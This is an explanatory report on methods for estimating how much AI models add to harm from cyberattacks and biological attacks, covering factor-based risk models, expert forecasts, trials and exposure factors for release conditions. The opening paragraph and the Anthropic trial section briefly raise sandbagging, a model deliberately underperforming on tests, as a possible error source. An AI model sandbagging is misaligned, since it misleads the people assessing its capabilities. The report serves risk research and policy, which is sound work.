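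However, if the score is wrong, every factor that depends on it will be wrong too. Testers may not have found the best way to use the model, or the model may deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Either problem would lower the estimates for many stages and scenarios at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would matter more than any other in a risk model that included it.

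The fifth step is also slow. A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts who know both AI and cybersecurity. SaferAI saves some of that time by not asking about stages that already succeed more than 85% of the time without AI, since AI can't improve them much. It has also tried using language models in place of the experts.

### A worked example

The table continues the invented example of the ransom gangs. It treats each factor as a single known number to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

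| Factor | Baseline | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 200 | 240 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Attempts per actor per year | 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 25% |
| Probability of success | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.80 | 51% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | 1.10 | 8% |
| Annual harm | $60 million | about $190 million | 3.2 | 100% |

Without AI, the gangs make 600 attempts a year and succeed in 30 of them. With AI, they make 960 attempts and succeed in about 86. Annual harm rises from $60 million to about $190 million, so the marginal risk is about $130 million a year. Harm more than triples even though no single factor doubles.

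The increase is harder to divide among the factors. Changing one factor at a time, while the others stay at baseline, adds $12 million for actors, $20 million for attempts, $48 million for success and $6 million for damage. These add up to $86 million. The other $44 million of the increase arises because the factors multiply one another. For example, the extra gangs also make more attempts and succeed more often.

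Logarithms give a consistent way to divide up the whole increase, because they turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 1.8, the ratio for success, is 0.588, which is 51% of 1.153, the logarithm of the overall ratio. The same calculation gives the other shares in the table, and all the shares add up to 100%.

These shares are useful for comparing factors, but they don't show how much harm a safeguard would prevent. If a safeguard brought the probability of success back to 5% and changed nothing else, annual harm would fall from $190 million to about $106 million. This would remove 65% of the increase, more than the 51% in the table, because the other factors also add less harm when fewer attacks succeed.

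In this example, nearly half of the increase comes from more gangs, more attempts and greater damage. A capability test that measured only whether AI helps an attack succeed would miss that part.

### Combining uncertain numbers

In practice experts give ranges. For each factor they state the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, along with how confident they are that the truth lies between the two ends. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI converts these answers into a PERT distribution, a curve that project planners first used for estimating how long a task will take. Its mean is

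mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the minimum, m the most likely value and b the maximum. Suppose the damage from a successful attack is at least $0.5 million, most likely $1.5 million, and at most $5.5 million. The mean is (0.5 + 6 + 5.5) / 6, or $2 million, which is the baseline figure in the table. It is higher than the most likely value because the damage can go much further above $1.5 million than below it. In SaferAI's version, a and b are not simply the ends of the expert's range. A computer chooses them so that the curve fits the confidence the expert expressed. For probabilities, SaferAI uses a similar curve that runs from 0 to 1.

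Analysts then combine the curves by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a random value for each factor, with more likely values drawn more often, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for annual harm. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the results show how likely each level of harm is.

Suppose the analysts are 90% sure that each with-AI factor in the table lies between half and double the figure given. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for annual harm runs from a quarter of the central estimate to four times it, or about $48 million to $760 million. Multiplying the four lowest values would give a sixteenth of the central estimate, which is below this range because all four factors are unlikely to be that low at once. The analysts could also report about a 78% chance that the harm exceeds $100 million a year,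 which a regulator with that limit could use directly.

The bottom of this range is below the $60 million baseline, but this doesn't mean AI might reduce the harm. If the analysts overestimated the number of gangs, for example, they probably did so in both columns of the table. Comparing the columns partly cancels such errors, so the 3.2-fold increase may be more reliable than either dollar figure.

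The 78% is the chance that *average* annual harm exceeds $100 million, because SaferAI's sampling covers the experts' uncertainty about averages but not random variation from year to year. With 86 successful attacks a year, the difference may be small. It matters much more for rare disasters, where an average is a poor guide to how bad a single year could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they recommend modelling those events separately. This limitation is serious because laws on frontier AI are mostly about such events.

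SaferAI arranges the stages in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how they depend on one another. Each box, or node, stands for something uncertain, and arrows show which nodes influence which others. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. When analysts learn the state of one node, a program updates the probabilities of the rest.

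For example, suppose that 20% of attackers are skilled. Skilled attackers have a 50% chance of getting into a network and, once inside, a 50% chance of avoiding detection. For other attackers, both chances are 10%. Averaged over all attackers, each chance is 18%. But 56% of the attackers who get in are skilled, so they are more likely than the average attacker to avoid detection. About 5.8% of attackers succeed at both stages. Multiplying 18% by 18% ignores skill and gives 3.2%, little more than half the correct figure.

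SaferAI's published version includes only some of these links. For example, it doesn't connect the number of actors to the probability of success, although easier attacks should attract more attackers.

Even a good estimate for one scenario covers only part of the total risk from an AI model. SaferAI found that scenarios had to be very specific before experts could estimate them credibly, so it gave up some breadth. To compare the results with a general limit on harm from cyberattacks, analysts must judge how much of that harm their scenarios represent. If the ransom gangs account for a fifth of the harm that the limit covers, the $130 million implies about $650 million in total, but only if AI helps the other attackers equally.

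### Broad bands instead of precise numbers

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a technique from nuclear and aerospace engineering. They prioritize breadth, arguing that a rough answer about the most important risks is often more useful than a precise answer about a minor one.

Assessors work through a long list covering an AI system's capabilities, areas of knowledge and means of acting on the world, as well as the parts of society it could affect. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harms become possible. The system could cause harm by doing something well, such as helping with a cyberattack, or by doing something badly, such as giving a wrong diagnosis. Assessors then assign each scenario a likelihood band and one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally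 catastrophic. A spreadsheet compiles the results into a report card.

For the likelihood, Murray and colleagues quote this formula from the framework:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

With invented values of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.01, the result is 0.0003, or about one in 3,300. An assessor using tenfold bands would report "between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000". Doubling or halving any one of the three inputs would leave the result in the same band. Bands are a sensible way to present numbers that nobody knows precisely, and they let assessors cover many more scenarios than SaferAI can.

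However, wide bands can hide large changes. With tenfold bands for damage, the increase from $60 million to $190 million in the worked example would show up because it crosses $100 million, but a similar threefold increase from $20 million to $63 million would stay within one band. The formula also has no separate terms for the number of attackers or attempts, so it can't show which of them AI has changed.

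Under the framework, assessors who disagree re-examine their reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. This guards against missing a danger, but it makes the estimate cautious, so comparing it with an average from SaferAI's method would be misleading. The framework therefore seems better suited to finding neglected risks than to measuring whether a new model has increased a known one. Murray and colleagues also warn that such a systematic search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

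### A network that estimates whether a threshold is crossed

Jackson and colleagues, from the University of California, Berkeley, also propose a Bayesian network. Its final node represents the risk threshold, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". The main result is the probability of each state, whereas SaferAI's main result is an amount of harm.

They illustrate the idea with phishing. Some nodes stand for the attackers' abilities, such as how well AI writes a message, and others for defences, such as email filters. Together these determine the probability that an employee opens a malicious email. The evidence can come from many sources. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked links in automated, personalised phishing messages. The rate was about the same for messages written by human experts, but only 12% for traditional phishing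 messages. In the same study, an AI model detected about 97% of phishing messages without wrongly flagging any legitimate ones. A network can include both findings, whereas a test of attacking ability would include only the first.

Analysts can also set the network's last node to "intolerable" and see which conditions most likely led there, or change one node at a time to find which defence would reduce the risk most. This could help a government decide what to monitor, even if it didn't trust the final probability.

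A Bayesian network can require somebody to supply a large number of probabilities. If a node has four possible states and depends on five other nodes with four states each, its table must cover 1,024 combinations with three independent probabilities for each, or 3,072 numbers for that one node. Standard networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent defenders improving their filters in response to better phishing and attackers then adapting.

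Jackson and colleagues have so far built only small "toy" networks, and they report that no standard method exists for converting test results into the probabilities a network needs. They also concede that their sample threshold is still somewhat vague, with wording such as a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". Unless someone defines "intolerable" as a particular amount of harm, a 30% probability of reaching it is hard to compare with any other risk. Jackson and colleagues accept that society has to choose the threshold because statistics can't.

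### Measuring what an attack costs

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, examines how AI changes the cost of attacks, but does not estimate their probability or damage. The researchers reason that sophisticated attacks have been rare partly because they are expensive, so the main danger is that AI will make them cheap. They compare their approach to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods. Their basket contains seven types of attack, which they chose after analysing more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks.

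For each type of attack, the researchers look for bottlenecks, defined as stages that take at least 10% of the attacker's total resources. They then test how far AI can reduce the cost of those stages, and plan to use the results to give each AI model a "cost differential score".

To check the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The researchers priced the experts' time at a salary of $500,000 a year. Preparing the malicious tools (weaponisation) was the most common bottleneck, taking about 36% of the resources on average and costing about $207,000. Gathering information about the target (reconnaissance) took 19% and cost about $45,000. Some of the averages are sensitive to outliers. The steps after attackers get in cost $525,000 on average, but $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers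 reached many organisations through one company's software updates.

Each stage's share of an attack's cost limits how much AI can save at that stage. If weaponisation accounts for 36% of the cost, AI that halves the cost of that stage reduces the total by 18%, and AI that eliminates it reduces the total by 36%. To make the whole attack much cheaper, AI would have to help with several stages. Defenders can use these shares to decide which AI abilities to watch.

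A regulator can't estimate harm just from how much cheaper an attack becomes. To put a dollar figure on the harm, an analyst would need to know how many more attacks criminals would attempt, how many would succeed and how much damage they would do. A stage can also be cheap for the attacker but likely to fail. In the ransom gang example, 70% of businesses have usable backups, which cost the gangs almost nothing but greatly reduce their success. Rodriguez and colleagues have published how many test challenges an early-2025 model solved and a chart of where costs might fall, but not yet any savings in dollars.

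Murray and colleagues prefer to measure uplift by probability rather than cost, because probability applies to more kinds of risk and because cost combines time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one another. But they accept that cost may be simpler, and they consider the two approaches complementary. For example, analysts could use a fall in the cost of an attack to estimate how many more attempts each gang would make. They could also use the search by Wisakanto and colleagues to find scenarios that SaferAI's selection would miss.

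According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, researchers have not yet agreed on which structure suits which kind of AI risk. So if two teams assessed the same AI model using different structures, they would find it hard to tell whether they disagreed about the facts or had only structured their estimates differently.

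## What have estimates for cyber attacks and biological weapons found?

The fullest use of SaferAI's method so far covers nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated the yearly damage from each kind for attackers with little or no AI and for attackers with unrestricted access to the best AI models of October 2025. (Some later papers cite this report as Barrett et al.) The estimated damage was higher with AI for seven kinds of attack and lower for two.

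| Attack | Attacker | Target | Estimated harm with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, then redirecting an invoice payment | One amateur | Small firms, regional banks | Higher (largest increase) |
| Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | One to three people | Clinics, law firms, schools | Higher |
| Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | One to three people | Small and medium firms | Higher |
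| Flooding a website with traffic | About ten professionals | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Higher |
| Ransomware | About ten professionals | Small and medium firms | Higher |
| Ransomware | About ten professionals | Large firms | Lower |
| Sabotage of the power supply | A leading hacking institution, usually a state's | Regional electricity company | Higher |
| Sabotage of the power supply | A leading hacking institution, usually a state's | Electricity company with 7–9 million customers | Higher |
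| Espionage | The top unit of a leading state | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Lower |

The increase was largest for invoice phishing because AI models can already write convincing personal emails and gather information about their recipients.

The two decreases are probably not real. Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small firms, so SaferAI relied mostly on language models that simulated experts. The models attributed the decreases to current AI tools sometimes misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down. But attackers this skilled could notice the problem and stop using the tools, so AI should not leave them much worse off.

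The estimating procedure also contributed. Many of the baseline ranges were lopsided, with a small chance of very high damage, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more even ranges. This can lower the average even when the best guess goes up. In an invented example, suppose an attack without AI does between $0.5 million and $7.5 million of damage, most likely $1 million. The PERT formula gives a mean of $2 million. If a simulated expert then puts the damage with AI between $0.8 million and $2.4 million, most likely $1.2 million, the mean drops to about $1.3 million, although the expert thinks AI makes a typical attack worse. The same effect lowered some individual factors in three of the scenarios where total harm rose, so the estimates of those increases may be too low.

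### What drove the increases

None of the four factors (actors, attempts, success and damage) was the main cause of the increase in risk across all nine attack scenarios. A factor that explained most of the increase in one scenario often contributed little in another, or fell. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest cause, partly because the simulated experts expected that further attempts would attract the police. Neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more from AI.

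In the estimate for data theft with bought passwords, AI greatly raised the number of attacks but not their chance of success, so total harm went up. A test of whether AI helps the attack succeed would have missed this increase.

SaferAI also looked for signs that AI would let criminals move on to bigger targets, but found no clear ones for ransomware. The number of gangs attacking small firms rose with AI, while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. The most useful result for defenders may be that AI helped most with three stages of an attack: getting into the network, running malicious code there and causing the final damage. However, this pattern varied a lot between scenarios.

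Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the wide ranges support that advice. For ransomware against small firms, the 90% range for yearly damage with AI runs from about $9 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. That range includes the $102 million they calculate for the same gangs without AI. They think the results are still useful for ranking risks and for seeing whether a risk is rising or falling. The ranking may be useful, but the procedure can turn an increase into a decrease, so it is not a safe guide to the direction of a risk, at least until human experts have checked more of the scenarios.

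### A model that solves every task

SaferAI also estimated the harm if attackers had an AI model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks it used, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench tests whether a model can find security flaws in real software. Estimated harm was higher still with such a model. For ransomware against small firms, the most likely value nearly doubled, from about $103 million a year with the AI of October 2025 to $196 million.

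Leading models are now close to this level on Cybench, at about 93%, compared with 55% for the model SaferAI used. Their performance on BountyBench is less clear. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues gave the best result as 5 of 47 tasks, or about 11%. That is no better than the 12.5% SaferAI used for an OpenAI model in 2025, so it probably reflects old tests, not a halt in progress. Given the network-attack results of April 2026, SaferAI's October 2025 estimates are almost certainly out of date.

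SaferAI uses the BountyBench benchmark to estimate how many gangs attack small firms, how often they attack and how easily they get in. It would need new BountyBench results to update those estimates.

### How much harm does cybercrime already do?

SaferAI's figures cover particular attacks, so a regulator also needs to know the total harm from cybercrime to judge how much an increase matters overall. The GovAI report *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. The highest, $22.5 trillion, came from a 2018 RAND model and is better read as a theoretical maximum, since it equals about 22% of the world's economic output.

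Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes online fraud as well as hacking. Individuals lose about $200 billion directly. Businesses and other organisations lose about $200 billion, including what they spend on recovery, and prevention costs about another $100 billion. The estimate leaves out costs that are hard to price, such as stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations.

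The business figure starts from a UK government survey of 2,180 firms. In the previous year, 43% had detected a breach or attack, and 16% of those had suffered some loss or damage. Their worst incident cost £8,260 on average, which comes to about $726 per firm across the whole survey. The survey covered only the cost of the worst incident, so Lukosiute and colleagues tripled the figure to allow for the others. They then scaled it up to all 1.43 million UK businesses with employees, to the public sector, and to the world economy. The result is about $180 billion, which they round to $200 billion.

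The tripling is a guess, and the estimated total depends heavily on it. Firms that detected attacks had about 20 a year on average. The worldwide total for businesses would be about $60 billion if only the worst attack cost anything, and about $1.2 trillion if all 20 cost as much as the worst. Lukosiute and colleagues reasonably think the true total is nearer the lower figure, because a few bad incidents usually cause most of the damage.

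The estimate for individuals is based on a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which put the average yearly loss from six types of cybercrime at $49 per person. The calculation assumes that these six types make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, as they did in FBI data from around the time of the survey. By 2024 their share had fallen to 14%, as other crimes such as cryptocurrency investment fraud grew. Using 14% would raise the estimate for individuals to about $440 billion and the overall estimate to about $740 billion. The higher total is still within the 90% range, but it suggests that $500 billion may be too low.

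Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI for 2024, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion. Much of the gap arises because reports to the FBI come mostly from Americans, and the world economy is 3.8 times the size of the American one. Most victims also never report the crime. The head of the FBI's complaint centre said that only 10–12% of victims filed complaints in 2016. The FBI figure also covers mainly direct losses and leaves out most of what victims spent on recovery and prevention.

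Multiplying the FBI's figure of $16.6 billion by 3.8 to include the rest of the world and by 10 to include unreported crime gives about $630 billion in direct losses alone. Lukosiute and colleagues suspect that this is too high, because people who lose a lot are probably more likely to report it. If victims reported 90% of losses, the same calculation would give about $70 billion. The FBI figure is therefore compatible with a total of $500 billion, but is not enough to confirm it.

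### Would anyone notice AI's effect?

If the baseline is $500 billion, AI would have to increase cybercrime by 20% to add $100 billion a year, which is roughly the scale of harm that OpenAI's safety policy defines as severe. An increase of 0.2% would add $1 billion, the figure for property damage in the American state laws. However, those laws count damage from a single incident, and most cybercrime consists of many small losses, so AI could add $100 billion a year without causing any incident that meets the legal definition.

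Lukosiute and colleagues doubt that anyone could detect such an increase in the totals, partly because the range is so wide. The share of victims who report crimes, the definitions and the mix of crimes also change over time. These changes can hide a trend, which an error that stayed the same every year would not. The researchers suggest watching for more direct signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software, criminals' discussions of AI tools, and changes in whom fraud operations hire. A standing panel of specialists would then judge whether AI had raised the harm from each type of crime by, say, 20%.

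Defenders also use AI, and Lukosiute and colleagues think its net effect on cybercrime could be beneficial. SaferAI's models leave out new defences because its researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. This expectation may be right for small firms and public bodies with little money for security, but is less convincing for large companies. The nine estimates are therefore better read as the harm AI could add if defences stayed the same.

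### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Researchers estimating biological risk have very few past attacks to count, so they rely much more on asking people for probabilities. For the Forecasting Research Institute, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest such survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting tournaments, how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028.

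The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then asked how the answer would change if AI models had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median rose to 1.5%. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to an average of at least 1,200 extra deaths a year. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

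Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. If the forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's forecast for 2028 should therefore be 1.5%. But participants who thought this ability was years away may have imagined a model that was more advanced in other ways, or overestimated how much the test shows about real laboratory work. If so, the early result is a reason to revise the 1.5% as well as the date.

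The experts surveyed also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a dangerous laboratory task, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. With two kinds of safeguard in place, that estimate fell to 0.4%, which removes about 90% of the increase. Under the first, AI companies would keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect the models against "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting round a model's refusals. Under the second, governments of major economies would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The experts assumed these measures were already in force, so the estimate doesn't show how likely governments and companies are to achieve this.

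### A calculation for lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) broke the problem into steps, much as SaferAI did for cyberattacks. The report covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimated how many people have a relevant education, what share of them have the skill and could avoid being stopped, how many of those would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to cause an epidemic, and how many people would die.

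In the main AI scenario, a controlled trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to complete a difficult laboratory task. A panel of experts also rates attack plans made with AI's help as satisfactory. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly probability without the AI ability | With it | Ratio |
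|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, median expert | Any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 7 |
| Righetti's reviewers, median | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 6 |

The estimates in the three rows are closer than one might expect, but they are not independent. Righetti is an author of both studies and used data from a forecasting survey as an input, and the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis when they gave their own numbers.

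In the AI scenario, the number of people who could carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have less training, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to attempt an attack than people with a doctorate in laboratory biology.

The main disagreement with sceptics is probably over how many people would attempt an attack. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in biology and biomedicine, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, which suggests that lack of skill is not the only thing preventing them. Righetti's baseline is consistent with that, since it implies a serious attack only about once in 130 years, even with 89,000 people able to attempt one. With AI, the interval falls to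 about 19 years, mostly because many more people would be able to attempt an attack. If the people who gain the ability are even less inclined to use it than Righetti assumes, AI adds much less risk.

In the AI scenario, the estimated number of deaths rises from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. These death estimates appear to be medians, and a few very bad outcomes pull the average well above the median. The 90% range for the AI scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. If the uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average would be about four times the median. A government that plans for average losses would need a considerably higher number than 14,000.

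Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. Righetti's range for the probability with AI is 0.15% to 13%, so a regulator with a limit of 1% a year couldn't tell from it whether the risk was above the limit.

### Trials with and without AI

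Controlled trials could replace some of this guesswork because they directly measure how much AI helps. The effects in early trials were small. Anterola and colleagues describe a 2024 RAND trial in which some teams planned an attack using only the internet and others could also use AI. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were.

In Anthropic's trials, experts who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written laboratory protocols as those without it, and with Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 in advance as the level for concern. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be chance. Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model) could also explain the dip.

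The company Active Site ran a more realistic trial in mid-2025. It randomly assigned people to work with or without AI and measured their skill in a real laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that, after seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. This was presumably because AI had helped less than they expected.

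The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, they would associate this with only a doubling of outbreak risk. This is a much weaker link than in Righetti's calculation, where a roughly tenfold increase in skill among people without doctorates contributes to a sevenfold increase in risk. The two are not strictly comparable, because Righetti's scenario also includes help with planning and assumes that more people would try. Still, the forecasters seem to expect the remaining obstacles to stop most people AI helps in the laboratory.

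Written tests give a more alarming picture than the trials. On the virology test used in the forecasting survey, leading models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. The difference may arise because laboratory work requires hands-on skill that people can't get from reading good advice, or because the trial participants used models that are now well over a year old. A new trial with current models would help distinguish between these explanations, and would be more useful than another written test.

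### Why there is no numerical limit for biology

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common threshold for AI companies. They proposed one for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe their lower biological threshold in similar terms, as significant help for people with limited expertise or resources, so the companies' wording was not the main obstacle.

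The obstacle was the lack of a suitable measurement. For cyberattacks, the simulated corporate network tests an attack from start to finish, and the best models still fail it some of the time. Anterola and colleagues found no biological test that covers the whole chain, that outsiders have validated and on which models can still improve. Written tests mainly cover the stages that depend on knowledge, and models have reached the top of the scale on some of these tests. Anthropic's trials come closer to covering the whole chain, but nobody outside the company can repeat them.

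They also lacked estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. The RAND trial compared AI with an internet-only baseline but assessed only whole plans. SaferAI's expert study examined individual stages, but for cyberattacks. These estimates matter most for the stages that depend on physical access and practical skill, where Anterola and colleagues think most would-be attackers would currently fail.

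Anterola and colleagues describe what a future threshold might look like. Analysts would simulate the whole chain many times, using experts' ranges for each stage. The threshold would apply if AI at least doubled the chance of success at the 90th percentile of the results and the gains came from the practical stages. The researchers add the second condition because they think gains at the knowledge stages barely change the overall chance of success.

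That reasoning needs care, because doubling the chance of success at any one necessary stage doubles the overall probability. Suppose the knowledge stage succeeds 40% of the time and the practical stage 1% of the time. AI that raises the first to 80% doubles the overall probability from 0.4% to 0.8%. The practical stage is the bottleneck because it has much more room to improve, but a threshold that ignored gains at the knowledge stage could miss a doubling of the risk. It would be safer to count gains at every stage and check separately whether the practical barriers are weakening. Anterola and colleagues cite several recent systems that automate parts of laboratory work, and they regard the protection from those barriers as temporary.

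### Why cyberattacks are easier to estimate, up to a point

The main advantage in estimating cyber risk is that attacks happen every day, so SaferAI could check its model of ransomware attacks on small firms against real payments. The model implies that the gangs it covers collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling this to everyone thought to work in ransomware gives about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, recorded for 2024. The check is rough because it assumes that every gang member earns about the same, but a model that was wrong by a factor of ten would probably have failed it.

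Cyber data have serious gaps too. Attackers seldom publish their failures, and victims often don't disclose attacks. Murray and colleagues found that two security companies' figures for even something as simple as the average ransom differed by a factor of about four. Better data can correct such estimates. But for a biological attack, nobody has observed the number of serious attempts per year, the chance that one succeeds or the number of deaths that would follow, so experts can't check their estimates against data, even if they refine them.

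Forecasts of biological harm are at least easier to check than forecasts of cyber harm. Forecasters can agree in advance on what would count, and an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be obvious, although its origin might not be. AI could add tens of billions of dollars a year to losses from cybercrime without anyone being able to prove it.

Data on everyday fraud and ransom payments are of little use for estimating how likely the worst cyberattacks are. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to cut off power to around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

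## How do release conditions and safeguards change the estimate?

In SaferAI's cyber estimates, attackers have unrestricted access to the best AI models. In practice, a developer decides who can use its model and can watch what they do with it. To account for release conditions and safeguards, an analyst has to estimate how many attackers can get access, how much they can use the model, whether they can copy and alter its weights, and how often safeguards stop them.

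### The exposure factor

Anterola and colleagues combine these answers into an exposure factor. This is a multiplier for how much AI-enabled harm a release condition allows, with public access through the developer's own service set to 1:

harm under a release condition = exposure factor × harm with public access

They build the factor from five parts:

exposure factor = access × capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage

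Access is the share of attackers who can gain access to the model, and capability is how much of its dangerous ability they can still use. Throughput is how heavily they can use the model, and detection failure is how much misuse the developer's monitoring misses. Leakage covers ways around all of these controls, such as stealing the model's weights.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's vetting lets in 5% of criminals, who can use 40% of the model's ability at half the normal volume. Monitoring misses 20% of what they do. Multiplying these gives 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002. If leakage adds 0.001, the exposure factor is 0.003. Better vetting couldn't bring it below 0.001, because vetting doesn't stop someone who steals the weights.

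Multiplying the factors for vetting and detection can understate exposure, since an attacker skilled enough to pass the vetting is probably also better at avoiding detection. Anterola and colleagues partly allow for this by using separate factors for five levels of attacker. The table shows the lowest and highest levels, with the total harm they calculate for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview.

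| Release condition | Factor for low-skilled criminals | Factor for state hackers | Added cyber harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| In-house only | about 0 | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Vetting is much better at keeping out amateurs than at keeping out states, which can pose as legitimate customers. Open-weight models get a factor above 1 because users can remove the safeguards and build the models into automated tools.

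### How the calculation reaches $67.9 billion

The starting point is the estimate that cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues divide this among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimate how many extra attempts the AI model would cause, how many of those would succeed and how much each success would cost. For password phishing, they start from 80 million attempts a year, with AI adding 20%. Of the extra attempts, 12% succeed, at an average cost of $10,000:

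80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

High-volume crime, such as phishing, invoice fraud and ransomware against small firms, adds $49.65 billion. Ransomware and data theft against large companies add $18 billion, and the most sophisticated attacks add about $0.25 billion.

To find how much a developer would have to restrict the model, they divide the harm they are willing to accept by the harm with public access:

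$1 billion / $67.9 billion = 0.0147

Exposure would therefore have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year, or to about 0.7% for a limit of $500 million. Safety filters alone would fall far short, since they leave 58% of the harm. Vetted access, at about 0.5%, would be enough on these figures. Anterola and colleagues treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, and they don't claim that any company's vetting achieves it.

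### Weak points in the calculation

The exposure factors are guesses, and the conclusion about vetted access depends on them. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors". If vetting let through a little over three times as much harm as they assume, the total would exceed $1 billion. The $500 billion starting point is also uncertain. Across its 90% range, the added harm from public access rises from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, and the permitted exposure falls from 7.4% to 0.7%.

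Public access exceeds the limit across that whole range, so Anterola and colleagues are most confident about this result. But the result hardly depends on the ability they measured, which is completing a simulated network attack. GPT-5.5 completed the attack less often than Mythos Preview, but its total is still $55.9 billion. The total for a model that fails every run is $49.9 billion, because the figures for high-volume crime stay the same. Either public models were already adding tens of billions of dollars a year in harm before any of them could complete the attack, or the guesses about extra phishing and fraud are too high. The available data on cybercrime are too poor to tell which.

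The total may be too low because it counts only extra attempts, and criminals who were already active could also use AI to succeed more often. If they reached the success rates that Anterola and colleagues give for the extra attempts, the same inputs would produce about $164 billion for the three lower levels of attacker. The inputs also describe a model from April 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, announced the company's first model to reach its "Critical" cyber threshold. With the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The very small contribution from attacks on well-protected organisations would need to be re-estimated for such a model.

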